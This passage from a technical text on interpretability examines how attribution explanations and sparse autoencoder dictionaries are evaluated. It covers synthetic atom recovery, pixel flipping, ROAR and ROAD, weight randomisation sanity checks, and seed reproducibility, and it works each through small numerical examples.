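*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on data built from 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. The autoencoders had the correct number of atoms and used the correct number per example, 20. Three common types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) accounted for 67 to 73 percent of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the true atoms. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, recovered nearly all of them in the study's "constant" setting.

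Other experiments have succeeded under easier conditions. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), the training algorithm GBA recovered nearly all of 4,096 atoms in 128 dimensions, with only three atoms per example. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly finds, from theory and synthetic data, that sparse autoencoders generally recover all the true atoms only when the codes are extremely sparse.

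A rule of thumb from compressed sensing is that recovering K active atoms out of N requires more than roughly K · log(N/K) dimensions. For 3 active atoms out of 4,096, this is about 22, far below the 128 available. For 20 out of 3,200, it is about 102, slightly more than the 100 available. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the harder task was close to the limit of what any method could do. TopK's success shows that recovery was still possible in at least one setting.

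How to count a recovered atom also matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* finds the learned atom closest to each true one. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) instead pairs learned and true atoms one to one and measures how well each pair agrees. It also reports a uniqueness score, which is the number of different true atoms among the learned atoms' best matches, divided by the number of learned atoms. If the best matches of four learned atoms are "dog", "dog", "cat" and "car", the score is 3/4, which reveals the duplicate.

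### Merged and split atoms

Real concepts are often nested, which makes recovery harder. Every dalmatian is a dog, so an atom for dalmatians would never be active without the atom for dogs. A sparse autoencoder may then learn a single atom for the combination, an effect called absorption.

Merging two atoms can lower an autoencoder's penalty on coefficients but hide evidence from the explanation. Suppose the atom for dogs is (1, 0), the atom for dalmatians is (0, 1), and a picture of a dalmatian has the activation (1, 1). If the read-out weights are (2, −1), the score is 1, and the true atoms contribute 2 and −1. A merged atom pointing along (1, 1), scaled to length 1, rebuilds the activation exactly with a coefficient of 1.41. The two true atoms need coefficients that sum to 2, so the merged atom has a lower penalty. It contributes 1, and the explanation no longer shows the −1 that counted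 against the class. The reconstruction error is zero and the contribution equals the score, so neither check would reveal the problem.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover, merge or split nested atoms from a known dictionary. None of the 200 training runs recovered the whole dictionary or merged atoms in the way theory predicts. The autoencoders rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but only a small fraction of their atoms matched true ones, a result the paper calls a diffuse phase. The theory describes the optimal solution to the sparse coding problem, which training may not reach.

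These experiments test the atoms, not the contributions. *SynthSAEBench*, for instance, measures reconstruction, recovery, classification and sparsity, but not whether an attribution method ranks the atoms correctly. With a linear read-out, the ranking is easy to compute once the atoms are correct, but if they are wrong, as in the dalmatian example, even exact arithmetic cannot give the right ranking.

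For autoencoders trained on real language models, the true atoms are unknown, but researchers can test the learned atoms against a known property of the input. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows a method by Chanin and colleagues that uses the first letter of a word. It finds the atoms that best indicate, say, that a word starts with S, then counts the words starting with S that these atoms miss, which are signs of absorption. To detect splitting, it checks whether adding another atom improves detection of the letter by more than 0.03 on the F₁ score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. This can reveal that an atom labelled "starts with S" is unreliable, but the model may not have used the first letter for the prediction being explained.

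## Tests that remove inputs or atoms from a trained network

Ordinary trained networks come without known correct explanations for their predictions. One can still test an explanation by removing the inputs it ranks highest and measuring how far the score falls. This test doesn't assume which inputs should matter, but its result depends on what replaces the removed inputs.

### Pixel flipping

The standard version of the test is called pixel flipping, although it often removes small regions rather than single pixels.

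1. Rank the regions from the highest contribution to the lowest.
2. Remove the first region, for example by replacing it with grey or with random values, and record the new score.
3. Remove the next region as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Do the same in a random order for comparison.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, reduce the resulting curve to one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one image it is

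AOPC = [(f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽⁰⁾)) + (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽¹⁾)) + … + (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᴸ⁾))] / (L + 1)

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, and L is the total number of removals. They average this over all test images. A faster fall gives a larger AOPC.

Suppose an additive classifier gives a photograph a score of 4, and its four regions contribute 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1. Removing a region subtracts its contribution from the score.

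| Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest contribution first | 4, 1, −0.5, −1, 0 | 3.3 |
| Random, on average | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.0 |
| Lowest contribution first | 4, 5, 4.5, 3, 0 | 0.7 |

In an additive classifier, no order can beat the one based on the true contributions. However, the test uses only the order. An explanation that assigned 300, 2, 1 and 0 to the same regions would also get 3.3, although its numbers are wrong and it gives 0 to the last region, which lowered the score.

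Pixel flipping works better than occlusion when either of two parts of the input is enough to keep the score high. It leaves the first part out while removing the second, so the score falls once both are gone.

### Early results on images

In 2015, Samek and colleagues compared LRP with gradients and with deconvolution, a method that passes a signal back through the network and discards its negative values. They used 5,040 images from each of three data sets and replaced up to 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels (15.7 percent of the image) with random values. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three data sets, followed by deconvolution. LRP's epsilon rule scored slightly higher than its alpha-beta rule.

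With the same network, the gradient did better than a random order on photographs from MIT Places, at least for the first removals, but worse than random on those from SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradients were less reliable on SUN397 because the network had been trained on MIT Places. The gradient was also at a disadvantage because the maps recorded only its size, so a region that lowered the score could rank as high as one that raised it. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, although the test does not reward conservation.

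In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues repeated the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and filled in the removed pixels from their surroundings. Occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP all did much better than a random order. Integrated gradients lowered the score fastest at first, but its curve levelled off. In a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, removing the top 10 percent of the pixels eliminated most of the score but barely changed how the picture looked.

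Samek and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients had in effect built an adversarial example, an image with small changes that mislead the network. The pixels it chose did affect the prediction, so the ranking was not simply wrong. But a steep start to the curve is poor evidence that a method has found the whole pattern behind a prediction.

### Deleting words

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, applied the test to convolutional networks that sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They deleted up to 50 words from each of 4,963 posts by setting the words' vectors to zero, and measured accuracy instead of the score. They did this in three ways:

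- In correctly classified posts, they deleted the words that most supported the true topic. Accuracy should fall.
- In misclassified posts, they deleted the words that most opposed the true topic. Accuracy should rise.
- In misclassified posts, they deleted the words that most supported the wrong topic the network had chosen. Accuracy should rise here too.

LRP produced the largest change in all three tests. The comparison method, the squared gradient, did worse than random deletion in the second test. A square cannot be negative, so the words with the lowest values were those that hardly affected the network rather than those that opposed the true topic. The second test therefore checks whether a method can identify opposing evidence, which ordinary pixel flipping does not check.

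In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) tested a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and uses gates to control what it remembers. The network sorted film reviews into five levels of sentiment. The researchers removed up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences and joined the remaining words.

For correctly classified sentences, three methods did about equally well: occlusion, contextual decomposition (which also splits the output among words), and a version of LRP that assigns a product's whole contribution to the signal and none to the gate. Gradient times input came next, followed by the plain gradient. Three other versions of LRP were hardly better than random deletion. One of them splits each product's contribution equally between its factors, as AttnLRP does in transformers, so a rule that works in one architecture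 can fail in another.

Occlusion has a built-in advantage in this test because it ranks words by the effect of removing each one, and the test also removes words. LRP and contextual decomposition don't have this advantage, but separate evidence supports them. When a network had to add two numbers from a longer sequence, LRP, contextual decomposition, occlusion and gradient times input all gave contributions that correlated almost perfectly with the numbers.

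### Retraining after removal

The main objection to pixel flipping is that it creates inputs unlike the training data. A photograph full of grey holes may get a low score because no training image had such holes, even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent on normal photographs to 0.5 percent on the altered ones. A new network trained on altered photographs reached 63.53 percent, so most of the information was still there, but the first network could not use it.

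The Remove and Retrain (ROAR) benchmark computes an explanation for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. After each removal, it trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures that network's accuracy on the altered test images. A good explanation should lead to low accuracy.

On three sets of photographs, three popular methods did worse than a random choice of pixels after retraining: the gradient, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values). Without retraining, they had seemed to work. Squaring their values before ranking the pixels made them slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared explanations over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the explanations over such copies, did far better.

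ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. ROAR also gives one result for a whole data set, so it can't be used to judge the explanation of a particular image.

A more serious problem is that ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose a classifier detects faces only by the bookshelves behind them, and the explanation correctly highlights the bookshelves. ROAR erases them from the training images, the new network learns to use the faces instead, and accuracy stays high, so the faithful explanation scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all redundant inputs are gone, so they test several levels of removal. But the first classifier doesn't use the faces, so a faithful explanation of it need not rank them highly, whatever the level of removal.

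The difference between a network's inputs and informative inputs also affects the experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining. They fitted a linear model to artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

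They took this as evidence that the test without retraining was wrong. However, all 16 inputs shared a random disturbance. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative inputs to subtract this disturbance from the other four, so its weights on those 12 will generally not be zero. The original model did depend on these inputs, even though a retrained model could do without them. The fall in accuracy therefore reflected, at least in part, what the original model computed.

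### Better fill-in

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe another side effect of retraining in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR replaces it with a patch of uniform colour. The retrained network can then classify the image from the position of the patch. Its accuracy stays at 100 percent, so the good explanation looks useless.

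Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. C is the class, M is the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ is the altered image. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once we know the mask. The second term is the information the mask's shape gives about the class. If the removed pixels have a colour that occurs nowhere else, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the second. In the example with two equally common positions, the remaining pixels add no information, but the mask supplies one bit, which is enough to identify the class every time.

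Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the mask hard to detect by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. If two adjacent pixels are missing from a row between values of 0.2 and 0.8, each must equal the average of its neighbours, which gives 0.4 and 0.6 before the noise. Rong and colleagues report that this let them skip retraining without changing the results much, which reduced computation by up to 99 percent. Without retraining, the test also examines the original network rather than a retrained one.

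Filling in removed pixels can restore the information the test was meant to remove. An isolated pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so replacing it with their average removes little information. Removing a whole beak or wheel leaves a smooth patch from which nobody could reconstruct it. The test therefore puts explanations made of scattered pixels at a disadvantage, even if each pixel mattered. The method also relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

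### Blurring an explanation improves its result

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested whether the shape of the removed area matters. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, with two "explanations" that did not depend on the network. One removed random pixels, and the other removed a random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy after retraining.

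| Part of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The rectangle is a far better explanation by ROAR's standard, although neither contains any information about the network. This may partly explain why gradients did worse than random pixels in the original benchmark, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects, did so well.

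Song and colleagues then took real explanations and either blurred them or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the network or the image, so neither can add information about what the network did. The researchers made 81 comparisons for each operation, covering three data sets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal.

| Test | Blurring improved the result | Taking the local maximum improved the result |
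|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts record only the direction of the change, and some of the differences were small. An improvement after blurring may also be real, because averaging a noisy map can order the pixels better without adding information, just as averaging several poor measurements can give a better estimate. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias because it had no hidden information to bring out.

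*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result from running ROAR on the small images of CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), accuracy did not fall until 70 percent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the gap closed after the researchers smoothed their method's maps.

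Song and colleagues also give a small example in which ROAR assigns a better score to an explanation unrelated to the model. Each input consists of two random bits, and the label equals the first bit. Half of the time, an explanation identifies the first bit as the one the model relied on, and half of the time it identifies the second. Removing the identified bit therefore leaves the label predictable half of the time. Always ranking the first bit highest, regardless of the model, gets a better score because removing that bit always destroys the label. ROAR scores an explanation by how well it finds the inputs that predict the label, whether or not the model used them.

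### Training on masked inputs

Another approach is to train a network to handle missing inputs before the test begins. Eval-X, which *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes as a variation of ROAR, trains a separate network on randomly masked inputs and uses it to evaluate all the explanations. F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes the model being explained on partly masked inputs.

Random masks don't depend on the class, so the network can't learn to infer the class from a mask's shape, as it can in ROAR. One round of training is also enough for every explanation method and every level of removal. In FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues had used the same idea from the start, removing random parts of the birds during training.

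Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the new network may rely on other inputs. If half of the training images no longer show the bookshelf, the face classifier may start relying on faces. An explanation of the old network could then fail the test because the network has changed.

Fine-tuning with random masks may also prepare a network poorly for tests that remove the pixels an explanation ranks highest. Suppose each training mask removes every pixel independently with a probability of one half. A beak that covers 20 pixels then disappears completely in about one image in a million. If an explanation ranks the beak first, the test removes all 20 pixels together, and the fine-tuned network receives a kind of image that was almost absent from its training. Masking whole blocks or parts during training would help, but the experimenter has to choose their size and shape.

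### When the tests disagree

The test can also run in the opposite direction, removing the inputs with the lowest contributions first. The score should then stay high for as long as possible. Rong and colleagues found that the ranking of methods often changes with the direction, as it did for three versions of integrated gradients tested with ROAR. They also cite work by Tomsett and colleagues that found low agreement among tests without retraining.

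If we remove every input from an additive classifier without a constant and count the whole curve, the AOPC values for the two directions sum to the score, whatever the ranking. In the example with four regions, the values were 3.3 and 0.7, which sum to the score of 4. A ranking that does better in one direction must therefore also do better in the other.

This relation fails when inputs are redundant. Suppose the score is 3 · max(x₁, x₂) + 2x₃ and all three inputs are 1, which makes the score 5. Removing an input means setting that input to zero. The table compares two rankings.

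| Ranking | AOPC, highest first (larger is better) | AOPC, lowest first (smaller is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The first ranking is better for lowering the score quickly, which is best done by removing x₁ and x₂ together. The second is better for keeping the score high, because removing x₂ does not lower the score while x₁ is still there. Both results are correct because the two tests measure different things.

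Rong and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the information in the mask, and their fill-in makes the rankings more consistent. This example has no mask information and no unfamiliar image, so some disagreement would remain even with a perfect fill-in. Anyone who claims that one method is more faithful than another should therefore state the direction of removal, the fill-in and the amount removed.

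### Removing atoms

The same test applies to sparse codes. Removing atom i means subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the activation and running the rest of the network on the result. If only a linear read-out follows, the score falls by exactly the atom's contribution. Ranking the atoms by contribution then gives the best possible curve for that dictionary, even if the dictionary is bad, so the merged dalmatian atom from the previous section would pass. The test can detect a wrong contribution only when nonlinear layers lie above the code.

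Random atoms are a weak comparison, because most atoms in a sparse code are inactive and removing an inactive atom changes nothing. If 50 of 10,000 atoms are active, ten atoms drawn at random include 0.05 active ones on average, so removing almost any list of active atoms would have a larger effect. A fairer test uses random active atoms with coefficients similar in size to those of the listed atoms.

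Comparisons with single neurons have the opposite problem, since one atom can change many neurons. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the atom (0.6, 0.8) has a coefficient of 5, removing the atom sets both neurons to zero, while removing one neuron leaves the other unchanged. This may partly explain why Marks and colleagues found that removing a few atoms did as much damage as removing hundreds of neurons. Comparing removals that change the activation by the same distance would avoid this problem. CODEC's tests also avoid it, because they remove whole channels whichever kind of code selects them.

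The reconstruction error can distort the result in either direction. In the earlier example with a = (6, 8, 1), the network's score was 4, but the autoencoder's reconstruction gave −1. Atom 1 contributed 2.5. If we remove it from the reconstruction, the score is −3.5, which is 7.5 below the original. Two thirds of that fall comes from leaving out the error e. If we keep e, the score falls by 2.5, which equals atom 1's contribution.

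Keeping e can also hide an atom's effect. The penalty on coefficients tends to make them too small, as in the two-atom example, where the optimised code used 0.9 of an atom to represent an input that contained 1. After we remove the atom, 0.1 of the pattern remains in e. If nothing else is left in the vector, a normalisation layer scales this remainder back up to full strength, so removing the atom doesn't change the score.

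The main objection to pixel flipping also applies to correlated atoms, because removing one of them can create an activation that the network never produces. Suppose a dictionary splits a concept between two atoms, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which always occur together with equal coefficients. With coefficients of 5, they add up to the activation (8, 0). Let the score be 0.5a₁ − ReLU(−a₂), where (a₁, a₂) is the activation.

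| Removed | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (8, 0) | 4 |
| First atom | (4, −3) | −1 |
| Second atom | (4, 3) | 2 |
| Both atoms | (0, 0) | 0 |

Removing the first atom lowers the score by 5, more than removing both atoms does. The extra drop comes from a negative a₂, which never occurs when both atoms are present. The test would rank the first atom far above the second, although the two are always active together on real inputs.

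A direction found with labels can avoid this split. If the activation is (0, 0) on inputs without the concept, subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it gives a vector along (1, 0). Removing that one direction takes the activation to (0, 0), which would otherwise require removing both atoms. The labelled direction is better for removing a concept that someone has already named, but it can't reveal one that nobody has labelled.

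Replacing an atom's coefficient with its average instead of zero makes the change smaller, but it can still produce a combination of coefficients that never occurs in the data. Removing correlated atoms as a group avoids most such combinations, but the test then no longer measures each atom's contribution.

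## Tests that randomise the network or retrain the dictionary

An explanation of what a network learned should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. If it stays the same, it must come from the image, the network's architecture or the explanation method itself. An edge detector traces the outlines in an image without using any classifier, yet Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output looks strikingly like some popular explanations of image classifiers.

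### Randomising from the top down

Adebayo and colleagues gave the top layer of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, new random weights. They then randomised the next block as well, and continued down in 17 steps until no trained weights remained. After each step they explained the same image again and compared the result with the original explanation. They used four measures of similarity:

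- the rank correlation between the two sets of contributions
- the rank correlation between their absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each picture

The output of guided backpropagation hardly changed at any step, even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change.

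For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. This can happen because the input itself shapes the attribution. Suppose an image has two black pixels with the value 0 and four white pixels with the value 1, and randomising the network changes the gradient at every pixel. Gradient times input is still 0 at both black pixels.

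| Pixel | Value | Gradient times input, trained | Gradient times input, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | −4 | −2 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0, but the correlation between their absolute values is 0.5, because black pixels have a contribution of zero whatever the weights are. A picture that shows only the size of each contribution therefore keeps the outline of the white area. Landecker's additive rule has the same weakness on ReLU networks without biases, where it equals gradient times input.

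*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and also found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients dropped to nearly zero once the last layer was randomised. All the methods it tested that backpropagate the gradient unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights. They trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, then compared the explanations with those of normally trained networks. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

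Part of the resemblance to edge detection comes from the architecture. In a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU nodes are active. Across a uniform area, those nodes are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near edges, even if the filter is random.

### Noisy maps and surviving activations

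Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomisation test with a removal test on three image networks. In the removal test, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but in the randomisation test guided backpropagation did worse than all three. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, and removing whole patches may favour smooth maps. However, the researchers also give reasons to distrust the randomisation test that don't depend on this comparison.

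The first concerns SSIM. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and c is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and c is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.50, and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so they get almost the best possible result in a test that rewards dissimilarity. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

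The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it, so a faithful explanation must assign it no relevance both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 and found that LRP still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, but not lakes or grass.

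Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose a node adds up two equally sized groups of activations, using random weights centred on zero, and every activation in one group is ten times as large as every activation in the other. When the large activations' total is positive, the theorem of Binder and colleagues implies that the small activations' total exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time. The argument is weaker when small activations are numerous, and the figure rises to 25 percent if there are a hundred times as many of them.

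Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's values past the next few layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, most of the signal bypassed it. The class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar.

These arguments justify some similarity while the lower layers are still trained. They don't justify the results for guided backpropagation, whose maps remained the same after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. Under the positive-only rule, rank-one convergence also makes maps similar, and it is a more serious concern than surviving activations. A similarity score after randomisation can't distinguish between these two causes.

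### Changing the test

One revision is to compare contributions with their signs, which makes integrated gradients pass. Another is to choose the task more carefully, because the result depends on the data as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that if every photograph has one object in the middle, a trained and a random network may both produce its outline. The paper instead uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another the shape. The explanation should then move from one object to the other when the network changes, and differ from that of a random network. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so guided backpropagation can depend on training after all, at least on this task.

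Binder and colleagues suggest measuring change only at inputs that affect the lower layers and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They admit that both ideas are hard to define for networks in general. They also suggest that randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, because it destroys the strong activations first.

They accept the test as a check for whether the weights affect an explanation, but not as a way to rank methods that pass it. This seems right. A method whose explanations stay the same when the weights change can't show what the network has learned, such as whether a classifier relies on bookshelves. But a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass with an excellent score even though its explanations would be worthless.

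Researchers still read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 procedure to a new kind of vision transformer and finds low similarity after randomisation. It takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions, but low similarity only rules out an explanation that does not depend on the weights.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

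The same idea applies to sparse codes. If an autoencoder's atoms represent what a language model learned, one might expect much worse atoms from a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on activations from the normal models, the same models before any training, and models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed the normal models a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent meaning.

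To measure interpretability, Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 atoms from each autoencoder based on the texts that activated them. The language model then used each description to judge whether the marked words in other texts activated the atom. In many settings the scores for random and trained models were similar, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures followed the same pattern. The gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models, which fits an earlier result the paper cites, in which interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

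The structure of language may account for much of this. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of atoms, x = Φz, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The output is Wx = (WΦ)z, which has the same sparse code z but with atoms WΦ. An autoencoder could therefore find a meaningful code in a random network because that code was already present in the input text. ReLU layers complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with ReLU layers could preserve sparse structure and perhaps add to it.

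The atoms themselves differed in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, where many atoms responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "small". One atom in a trained model, by contrast, responded to phrases about economic development. An atom that responds to one word is easy to describe, so it can get a high score without representing anything the network learned.

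In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online forum discussion of the result, one participant summarises replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers as saying that the findings are valid but the scoring procedure partly explains them. This account is second-hand, though it is consistent with the difference in complexity. Heap and colleagues likewise claim only that high average scores can't establish that autoencoders found what trained models learn, not that autoencoders miss it.

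For a single prediction, this means that a clear label such as "trainers" is poor evidence that an atom reflects learned computation.

### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead keeps the language model as it is and randomises parts of the autoencoder. The main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 atoms and about 160 active per token. One baseline fixes the atoms at random directions and trains only the encoder and constants. Another trains the atoms but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. A third fixes the encoder's weights at random values and trains the atoms.

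The table compares them with a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder. "Description" is how accurately a language model predicts from an atom's description whether a text activates that atom. "Concept" is how accurately the best single atom detects a concept such as positive sentiment. Chance is 0.5 for both. "Editing" measures whether swapping coefficients can change one fact without changing others, for example changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language as French.

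| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Description | Concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for concept detection and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline achieves both scores. Across two language models and three layers, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better concept detection in 21 and better editing in 20, so "competitive" would be a fairer word than "match".

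The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 can reflect a lot of learning. Results from the paper's stricter versions weaken this objection. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the learned component can be at most 0.31, but the concept score was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68.

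A trained encoder can explain some of the rest, because it determines when each atom is active and the description test depends only on that. In the baseline with a random encoder, only about 30 percent of the atoms had a description accuracy above 0.7. The editing test also has some freedom, because it trains a mask to select which coefficients to swap, and a large dictionary offers many combinations.

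An atom contributes zᵢ(w · dᵢ) to a linear read-out. Training the encoder can give zᵢ a clear meaning while dᵢ is still a random direction, so the atom would have a convincing name but an arbitrary effect on the score. None of the four measures in the table would reliably reveal this, although poorer reconstruction would be a warning when the atoms are completely fixed.

### The same dictionary from another seed

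Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. If the atoms are the network's own units of computation, a different seed should lead to the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 atoms on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The autoencoders shared 30 percent of their atoms. Paulo and Belrose also found that atoms differed between seeds in several layers of three language models.

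*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports much lower figures for TopK autoencoders with eight times as many atoms as dimensions. It counts an atom as recurring only if it has a unique partner in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 2.7 percent of atoms recurred for Gemma 3 and 2.3 percent for Llama. The range was 1.1 to 3.9 percent when models with some weights removed were included. The 30 percent figure and these lower figures come from different models, dictionaries and matching methods, so the gap between them doesn't measure a decline.

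Even unrelated dictionaries have some similarity. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given atom has a cosine similarity of about 0.09, and this would be higher with fewer dimensions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares every result with random dictionaries. When computation was limited, reconstruction could appear converged while the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds was within 1.5 percent of the random level. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible atoms.

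*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* offers a possible reason why separately trained dictionaries differ. After 5 percent of training, one autoencoder explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with about 86 percent at the end, although most of its atoms had barely turned from their random starting directions. If the encoder can rebuild activations well from whatever directions are nearby, training would do little to make two dictionaries more alike.

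### One prediction, two dictionaries

Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly, and the read-out weights are (2, −1), so the score is 6 − 4 = 2.

| | Atoms | Coefficients | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 4 | 6 and −4 |
| Second seed | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | 5 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

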